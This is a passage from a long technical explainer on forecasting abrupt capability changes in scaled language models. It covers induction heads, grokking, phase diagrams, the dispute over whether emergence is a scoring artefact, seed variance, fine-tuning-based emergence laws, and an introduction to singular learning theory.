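# Can maps of sharp internal transitions help anticipate behavioural change in scaled models?

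## What a map of internal transitions is and what a forecast from it must do

Neural networks, the systems behind modern language models, mostly improve gradually as they get more training, more varied data or more size. Sometimes, though, a network's internal structure or behaviour changes greatly over a small range of training, data or size. Such a change is called a transition. Researchers have started to map transitions much as physicists map melting and boiling. The axes of the map are quantities that an experimenter can set, and each region shows the kind of solution a network reaches under those conditions.

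Large models are expensive to train, and developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a model's ability to predict text improves smoothly with scale, while its scores on individual tasks change more erratically. Researchers dispute how far the jumps in these scores are an artefact of scoring. If developers could use cheap experiments on small models to find where internal changes occur, they might know which abilities or behaviours to expect from a large model before training it.

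### Networks and what forms inside them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is in the billions or trillions for current language models. The parameters start at random values. In each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the network's predictions are poor) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run may have millions of steps. The network acquires its abilities through this process rather than having them programmed by hand. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is to predict the next token.

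Researchers often save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run. They can then examine what the network contained at step 1,000 or step 100,000. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares this work to embryology and the study of a finished model to anatomy.

A run also depends on its random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements, such as the starting parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, which can acquire the same ability at different times. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that were identical except for the seed, and they acquired the same copying ability anywhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400.

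Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens before it and brings in information from those with high weights. Anyone with access to the model can read these weights, so attention heads are a convenient place to look for structure.

In-context learning is the use of examples or patterns in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the weights. A model that receives the words "sea, mer; bread, pain; cat," and continues with "chat" has picked up from the prompt that the task is translation into French. Researchers measure this ability in two ways. Some count successes on specific tasks after a few examples. Others compare the loss on tokens late in a text with the loss on earlier ones, since a model that uses context well should do better as the context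 grows. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes both measures and uses the second. The two need not change together, so anyone predicting a change in in-context learning has to specify which measure they mean.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head raises the probability of "sat". The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token just before it. The position of "sat" therefore carries the information that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "sat". This dependence makes the previous-token head a precursor,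 an internal structure that forms before the behaviour it supports.

Grokking is when a network learns to generalise to unseen cases long after it has mastered its training examples. The standard example is clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and hold the rest back. The network soon answers all the training sums correctly but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training with no visible progress, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the effect occurs almost exclusively in closed problems of this kind, though language models have shown something conceptually similar.

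### Water, ice and a small network

An experimenter sets the temperature and pressure of a sample of water, so these are its control variables. To find out what state the sample is in, the experimenter measures something on the water itself. Sethna (1992), in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, explains that physicists look for the few variables that matter instead of tracking every particle in a material. Molecules sit in a regular lattice in ice and have no long-range pattern in liquid water, so a measure of how regularly they are arranged separates the two. Density also works, though it is a cruder measure, since ice floats. A number that identifies which of several structures a system has is called an order parameter.

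A phase diagram puts the control variables on the axes and marks which state the substance takes in each region. *Phase Diagrams*, a section of the textbook Principles of General Chemistry, gives figures for water. At ordinary atmospheric pressure and −1.0 °C, water is ice. Warming it past 0 °C melts it, and so does raising the pressure to 150 atmospheres at −1.0 °C. At 987 atmospheres, the melting point is −9 °C. Someone who has measured the boundary at a few points can draw a line through them and predict the state of a sample at an untested combination of temperature and pressure.

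Suppose a small network has to predict the next symbol in sequences that are each generated by a hidden rule. The experimenter decides how many different rules appear in the training data, and this number is called the task diversity. If there are four rules, the network can store all of them, recognise from the beginning of a sequence which one generated it, and use that rule to predict the next symbol. If there are 50,000, the network doesn't have room to store them all. It does better to learn a general procedure that estimates the rule from the sequence, which also works for rules absent from the training data.

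The experimenter trains the network many times, varying the number of rules (the task diversity) and the number of training steps, and measures an order parameter on each trained network. One candidate is how much attention a certain head gives to the symbol that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, which should be high if the network uses the general procedure and low if it uses the lookup. A plot of the measurements against task diversity and training steps shows a memorising region and a generalising region, with a boundary between them.

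Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, drew almost exactly this chart. Their rules were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, and their network was a two-layer transformer. They found four regions, because the network can memorise or generalise, and can do either using the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. The transition between the two ways of generalising was abrupt, but the one between the two ways of memorising was gradual, so a boundary on such a chart is not always sharp.

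A map of internal transitions needs control variables on its axes and internal structures or algorithms in its regions. Researchers also use the term "phase diagram" for charts that don't meet this requirement. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) plots two internal measurements: how easily documents can be distinguished using the network's representations of their tokens, and along how many directions the tokens within a document vary. Eight trained models all settled in a small central region, while most of 156 untrained networks drifted out of it. The chart separates trained from untrained models very well, but a developer cannot set either measurement and so cannot look up a planned model on it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses training time as its only control variable. Its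 order parameters are statistics of the model's output, such as vocabulary count and word length, which shift together between steps 230 and 250. This locates a change in behaviour during training but does not measure the internal structure.

### Time, data and size

This research uses three kinds of control variable, which writers easily confuse: time within a run, properties of the data (such as task diversity or how often phrases repeat), and model size. Only time varies within a single run, while the data properties and model size differ between runs. A within-run forecast predicts that something will appear later in the same run. An across-scale forecast uses smaller models to predict something about a larger one, and is the kind that would help a developer who has not yet started training. The word "emergence" refers to changes with model size, where larger models have an ability that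 smaller ones lack and that the smaller models' scores did not predict.

There is a respectable reason for sliding between training steps and model size. Kendiukhov describes a view on which emergent abilities are transitions during training, and loss predicts them better than the number of parameters does. A large model would then show an ability because it reached a loss that small models never reach. This may be right for some abilities, but it is a hypothesis about how the two axes relate, and a sharp bend in a curve plotted against training steps is not evidence for it. The axes are also hard to separate in practice, because developers usually train larger models for longer and on more data.

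The axes can also interact. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to fit linear relationships from examples in the prompt. Their main model began to solve new problems at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 distinct training tasks. The threshold rose when they added layers or widened the network. A dataset just varied enough to make a small model generalise could therefore leave a larger one memorising, so a boundary mapped at one model size may be in the wrong place for another.

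### Changes inside and changes in behaviour

An internal transition is a change in a model's structure, measured on its weights or the activity they produce, and a behavioural transition is a change in its outputs. Barez and colleagues stress that the two need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. In grokking, for example, a network learning clock arithmetic gradually develops a general method during the long plateau in test accuracy, while memorised answers still determine its output. Test accuracy jumps only when the general method is complete and the memorised answers drop out. Researchers can follow this growth with a progress measure, a number computed on the model's internals that rises gradually while a mechanism forms. Barez and colleagues also report controlled experiments in which many attention heads each took on induction-like behaviour slowly, but their combined effect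 was sharp.

Abrupt internal changes can also occur while the overall loss falls almost smoothly. Induction heads form within a narrow window of training, yet the overall loss curve shows only a small bump there. If a network acquires thousands of skills abruptly but at different times, the loss averaged over all text can fall smoothly throughout training.

Forecasting is easier when a gradual change inside the model precedes a sudden change in its behaviour, because the internal change can be measured beforehand. An abrupt internal change that coincides with the change in behaviour may fully explain it but give no warning.

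### From a map to a prediction

An argument from a map of small models to the behaviour of a larger one is a chain of four claims:

1. The internal change is real.
2. Researchers can calculate its position, or measure it early.
3. The position carries over to the larger model.
4. The structure determines the behaviour of interest.

Each requirement can fail while the others hold. An apparent change may appear only in one seed or under one way of measuring, so it should recur across seeds and show up in more than one quantity. Early measurement is hard because researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then compute it on old checkpoints, whereas someone watching a new run does not yet have the finished mechanism. For the map to carry over, the boundary can move, but there has to be a rule for how it moves. The thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured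 show that assuming a fixed position can be wrong.

The link between internal structure and behaviour probably gets too little attention. An induction head explains how a model copies a repeated phrase, but no one has found a comparable circuit for whether a model will help with a cyberattack or mislead its users, which depends on much more. Even where a circuit is known, Barez and colleagues note that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same, so a model may lack the known circuit and still show the behaviour.

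A forecast depends on every claim in the chain. If each claim had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about 40% of the time. Forecasts within a single training run are easier because they do not need the transition's position to carry over to a model of another size. For the same reason, their success provides little evidence about larger models.

### What a usable forecast needs

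Howe complains that earlier work offered warning signs without ever scoring them as forecasts, and sets out rules for scoring them within a training run. Most of these rules also apply across model sizes with small changes.

A forecast needs a named event and an unambiguous criterion for deciding whether it has happened. Howe at first counted an ability as present when a run reached half of its own best score, but one odd measurement late in training spoiled that definition, so Howe replaced it with a fixed score. The forecast also needs a predicted training step or model size for the event, and the forecaster must fix both the prediction and the rule behind it before seeing the outcome. This is rare, since according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour are retrospective.

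Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the event it predicts. Howe's results show why a forecast needs lead time as well as accuracy. Alarms based on the previous-token head and on the ordinary training loss both put the 30 runs in almost exactly the order in which they acquired the copying ability. The typical lead was 975 steps for the previous-token head but only 50 for the loss, which by then already reflected the change. For a forecast across scales, the equivalent of lead time is the difference in size between the largest model measured and the model being forecast.

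A single date is of little use without an error range, and the range must be calibrated so that, over many forecasts, nine in ten events fall inside the 90% intervals. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the predicted behaviour never appears. The miss rate alone is not enough, because an alarm that always goes off misses nothing. Howe created such runs by removing from the data the repetition that induction depends on, or by using single-layer networks, which cannot form the two-step circuit. A company that trains one very large model has no such set of runs to test its alarms on.

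Finally, the forecast has to beat the simpler method of plotting the test scores of smaller models and extending the curve. When scores rise steadily, even an accurate map of the internals may not improve on that method. The map is most likely to help when all the small models score zero, so that the extended curve is flat.

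## Test scores across model size and the dispute over sudden emergence

How much a map of a model's internals can add depends on how often smaller models' test scores fail to predict what a larger model can do. Researchers have argued over this since 2022, and much of the argument is about how they score the models' answers.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller models lack. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Their charts plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is roughly six times its parameter count multiplied by its number of training tokens. On each chart, the score stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then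 rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues called this change in behaviour a phase transition, but they measured nothing inside the models.

One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't rise sharply until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. The threshold therefore differed between model families, and Wei and colleagues warned against treating it as a fixed property of the ability, since better training data, for instance, could lower it.

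Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing with one example in the prompt. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, which extrapolating from GPT-3's flat scores would not have predicted.

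Wei and colleagues had already noted that a test which credits only completely correct answers can hide steady progress. On six of the tasks with jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models that scored near chance. They didn't think scoring was the full explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

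### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this doubt into a theory with testable predictions. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters grows. The probability *p* that the model produces the right token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly towards 1. Now score the model by exact match, where an answer of *m* tokens counts only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is *p* multiplied by itself *m* times. A gentler method is to count the wrong tokens, which number *m*(1 − *p*) on average. For answers of ten tokens, the two methods give these results:

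| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors in a ten-token answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one expected error but adds about 55 points. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability altogether.

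If this fully explains a jump, the jump is sharp but predictable. The exact-match score for an *m*-token answer is exp(−*m* × loss), so anyone who can forecast the loss can also forecast the score. For example, in a hypothetical family of models, the loss starts at 0.69 (a per-token accuracy of 0.5) and halves with every tenfold increase in size. On ten-token answers, successive models score 0.001, 0.03, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65. When plotted, the scores are nearly flat at first and then rise steeply. Yet anyone who knew that the loss followed a power law could have measured it on the two smallest models and calculated the other three scores.

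Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the theory on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Under token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily. When they added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes that errors are independent, which they acknowledge is false, so it reproduces the shape of the curves but not their exact values.

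Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. If jumps belonged to particular abilities, they should appear under most sensible ways of scoring those abilities. But two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. These were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The two metrics may simply be common, so the percentage would be more informative with a count of how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored its outputs with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. Luck may also have contributed, since the benchmark's tasks, metrics and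 model families combine into tens of thousands of curves, a few of which will bend sharply by chance.

The most direct demonstration that scoring methods can create apparent jumps comes from computer vision. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an attempt to produce sudden abilities in this field, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct images, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, certain cutoffs made the same networks seem to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but their scores jumped when the researchers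 gave credit only for getting several characters right together. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, showed the same effect on handwritten digits.

These experiments show that a metric can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but not that every published jump arose this way, and the paper explicitly allows that some may be real. Schaeffer was less guarded in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". A smoother metric may also fail to measure what people care about. A sum with nine digits right out of ten is still wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run, so usefulness can jump even when the underlying improvement is gradual.

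### A threshold that survives smoother metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against training loss instead of size, and found that models with the same loss had similar scores whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

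Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but this does not support the scoring explanation because the improvement did not reflect knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and a model that confidently picks options at random scores worse. A model can therefore improve to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly, and no model did better than 0.75 before its loss reached the threshold.

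This contradicts the idea that continuous metrics make jumps disappear, at least for these exams. It does not address the exact-match arithmetic, because Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems, which require a model to write out its answer. Scores also climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below the 2.2 threshold.

A threshold in loss is attractive to forecasters because loss falls with model size along a known kind of curve, so they can predict the size at which a model will reach the threshold. But Du and colleagues learned that the threshold was 2.2 from models that had already crossed it, and could not have worked it out from models still scoring at chance. The number also depends on the training text and how developers split it into tokens, so it doesn't apply directly to another developer's models.

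### Why a smooth log-probability may not help

The three researchers who proposed the scoring explanation later studied the problem again with six others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the result at each step in calculating the score tracked training compute.

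The calculation starts from the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation between this log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed the correlation little, but converting it to right or wrong weakened the correlation again. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

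The wrong options make multiple-choice scores hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with nearly all the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model, better at recognising what an answer should look like, gives these two answers 10% and 15%. The log-probability of the correct answer has risen, as the trend predicted, but the model's choice has gone from right to wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to size, data or compute, don't provide those probabilities.

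This makes smoother metrics much less useful for forecasting. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but it depends on the probabilities assigned to wrong answers, which change erratically, so a curve without jumps can still be hard to forecast. Open-ended skills such as programming are even harder to forecast because a working program can take many forms, leaving no single correct answer whose probability a forecaster could track.

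### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Tempting wrong answers can also flatten the score of a whole benchmark. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and grouped each benchmark's questions by how badly the smaller models did on them. They plotted each group separately, using a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability. As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions worsened and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, worsened, and then kept improving. Where the overall score looked flat, the two groups were moving in opposite directions. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions stopped getting worse.

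One of the hardest MMLU questions concerns the second law of thermodynamics and the direction in which heat doesn't flow. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² operations gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the simpler question and only later take the negation into account, so their performance dips before it recovers. They suggest that the dip on easy questions is due to double descent, in which a network's performance on new data worsens over a middle range of sizes and then improves again.

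On this account, models below the threshold are changing in ways that a finer analysis can detect, which weakens the claim by Wei and colleagues that small models show no sign of the later jump. This doesn't confirm the scoring explanation, because total scores on MMLU and an arithmetic task rose sharply even under the continuous metric. Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted, since other models will tend to do better on questions that one set of models happened to do badly on. Wu and Lo found opposing trends, to varying degrees, on six multiple-choice tasks and don't claim that all jumps involve them.

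### Runs that differ only in their seed

Most charts in this dispute show one training run per model size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 runs per network size, varying only the random seed. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

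As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success is 10% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at a third. A researcher who trains one model of each size will most likely see the smallest fail and the largest succeed. The size at which the jump seems to occur then depends on whether the middle model happens to succeed.

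One change was abrupt even across all the runs taken together. Single-layer networks of every width added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never managed longer sums. At three layers, highly successful runs suddenly appeared, though most runs still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task, which a study with one run per size could easily have overestimated. Successful and unsuccessful runs also remained distinct groups under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

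Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller models split into two groups. Some scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around that level or above. The split also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, but the ordinary training loss varied across resets without forming groups.

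The jump in this experiment comes largely from learning the answer format. Format is a less likely explanation for the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their models improved early on RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format much like MMLU's.

Training runs of a larger model can still end in different behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more systematic. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the word-order rule, so size alone did not predict which rule a given network would follow.

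These results make it risky to infer a threshold from single runs, such as those in the 2022 charts. They are also evidence against the expectation that a jump will disappear under a continuous metric. For a developer planning one large run, the best forecast from model size may be a probability of success. A more precise forecast would require measurements on the run itself, as in attempts to predict the outcomes of individual seeds. Nobody knows how much the seed affects abilities in the largest language models, because resetting two layers of a finished model only imitates separate training runs.

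### Forecasting scores that have already left chance

Once some models score above chance, their behaviour alone can be used to forecast the abilities of much larger models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. Most of the models had gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Models with similar pretraining compute can differ widely after this stage, so for each amount of pretraining compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated a level that 98% of models should fall below, as a measure of what is attainable, rather than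 the average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this level using models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the share of newer models under the curve came within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended, because developers had learned to get more out of the same compute. The test was not very demanding, since the curve's average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, and a constant level that ignored compute had an error of only 3.6. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the check to amounts of compute that the earlier models already covered. Their result shows that the relation between compute and attainable scores can hold as new models appear, but not that it can predict the scores of a model larger than any in the data.

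Pretraining compute may also account for less of a model's performance as developers use more compute in later stages of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on chess models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters. After pretraining, the models went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. When more total compute was available, the split that worked best for solving chess puzzles on the first attempt tended to give a larger share to reinforcement learning.

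A new training method can break a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of AI progress, then checks each curve mainly on models from the following six months. Three measures had accelerated relative to a straight line through the data since 2023: a general index of capabilities, an index of mathematics scores, and the length of task that models complete half the time. The best description overall used one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

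These trends are measured over calendar time, so they are not evidence of a threshold in model size. Reasoning steps, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use all arrived within a few months, and Epoch AI does not separate their effects. It also cautions that the three accelerating measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Still, extending the trend from earlier models would have produced forecasts that were too low on those three measures. A map of model internals with only pretraining quantities on its axes would have had the same weakness, because those axes did not include the new method.

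### Forecasting while every model is at chance

Wu and Lo's opposing trends suggest a way to forecast a rise while a benchmark's total score is still flat. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the threshold. It then extends both curves, averages them and converts the average into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, which an S-shaped curve fitted to the total score missed. However, Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye from the full data and chose each curve's flexibility to suit the shapes they had observed, which a forecaster could not do before the rise.

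Snell and colleagues obtained advance information by fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models leave chance at an earlier stage of pretraining than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data makes the shift larger. By tracking how the shift shrinks as the data runs out, Snell and colleagues estimate where a model would leave chance with no fine-tuning at all. They call the resulting formula an emergence law, and it works as follows:

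1. Describe each score curve with two straight pieces. The score stays at a floor *B* while the pretraining loss *L* is above some value *E*, and rises with slope *A* once the loss is lower: score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*. The value *E* is the elbow, the loss at which the ability appears.
2. Take checkpoints from the training of a small model that is still at chance on the task. Fine-tune each one several times, on subsets of the task data of different sizes *D*.
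3. Fit a formula for how the elbow moves with the amount of data, *E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*. A single fit to all the fine-tuned scores yields *k*, α and *C* together with *A* and *B*, and gives the smallest subsets the most weight.
4. Set *D* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting *E* is the loss at which models should leave chance without fine-tuning.
5. Sample many sets of values that are compatible with the data, to get a range for *E* as well as a best estimate.

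In an invented example, if models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples first score above chance at a loss of 2.2, those fine-tuned on 500 at 2.1 and those fine-tuned on 50 at 2.0, the trend suggests that models given five examples in the prompt will first do so at about 1.9.

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models, using MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very near chance on all four benchmarks, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models scored above chance by the end of training. Fitted only to the 3-billion checkpoints, the law placed the elbow within 0.1 of its true loss on every benchmark. They then withheld the later checkpoints as well to test how far ahead the law could predict. On MMLU, it still succeeded when the first model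 past the elbow had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

Doubling both the parameters and the training tokens takes four times the compute, so this is a fairly short step ahead. The accuracy may also look better than it would in real use, because Snell and colleagues knew the outcomes and compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks before choosing the one that generally did best. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though another based on less compute had succeeded.

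Snell and colleagues also made a forecast whose outcome they did not know. Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, a difficult benchmark. They used the emergence law to predict that models trained on the same data would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no larger model trained in the same way.

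The law estimates where an ability begins, but it isn't designed to predict accurately how fast performance will improve afterwards. To use it, a developer has to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it, often a few hundred even for the small subsets. Snell and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform.

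They don't know why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It might speed up an internal change that further pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't show when prompted. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right. If the ability is already there, the model must contain some structure that supports it before the score moves. A researcher who could recognise that structure in still smaller models might extend the warning beyond a factor of four in compute.

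## Singular learning theory and the trade of accuracy against complexity

A theory of which structures can form in a network, and when one replaces another, would help forecasters. One candidate is singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It compares a network's possible solutions to a task by their accuracy and complexity. A simple, rough solution prevails when data are scarce, and a more accurate but more complex one replaces it once there are enough examples. In the simplest cases, researchers can calculate how many examples that takes.

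### Why counting parameters fails

One traditional measure of a statistical model's complexity is its number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion penalises a model with *d* parameters by (*d*/2) log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. This assumes that every setting of the parameters computes a different function, and that the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. Statisticians call models that meet both conditions regular. A straight line fitted to points is regular, because changing its slope or height always gives a different line.

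Neural networks are singular, which means that many weight settings compute the same function. A tiny network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* computes 6*x* whenever *ab* = 6, such as when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 or when *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. In many larger networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Other changes leave the output unchanged only because of what the network has learned. For example, if a neuron's output has no effect on the rest of the network, the weights into that neuron can take any value.

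The best settings of a singular model therefore form lines, surfaces or more complicated shapes instead of a single point, and a bowl is a poor description of the loss around them. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) names this degeneracy as the cause of both the classical approximation's failure and very large networks' ability to generalise. Parameter counting has another drawback when studying transitions because it assigns the same complexity to every solution a network can reach, whether the network has memorised its sums or learned to add.

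### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, differs from solution to solution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines it using *V*(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. If many changes to the weights barely increase the loss, the volume shrinks slowly and λ is small. The coefficient is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

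Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two loss functions, each with two weights. The first is an ordinary bowl, *w*₁² + *w*₂². The weight settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is half the number of parameters, as in any regular model.

The other loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss area works out as follows:

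1. A setting qualifies if |*w*₁| is at most √ε / *w*₂².
2. When |*w*₂| is below ε^(1/4), this limit exceeds 1, so every value of *w*₁ qualifies. These settings form a strip of area 4ε^(1/4).
3. For larger |*w*₂|, the permitted range of *w*₁ has width 2√ε / *w*₂². Integrating this over the remaining values of *w*₂ gives an area of 4ε^(1/4) − 4√ε.
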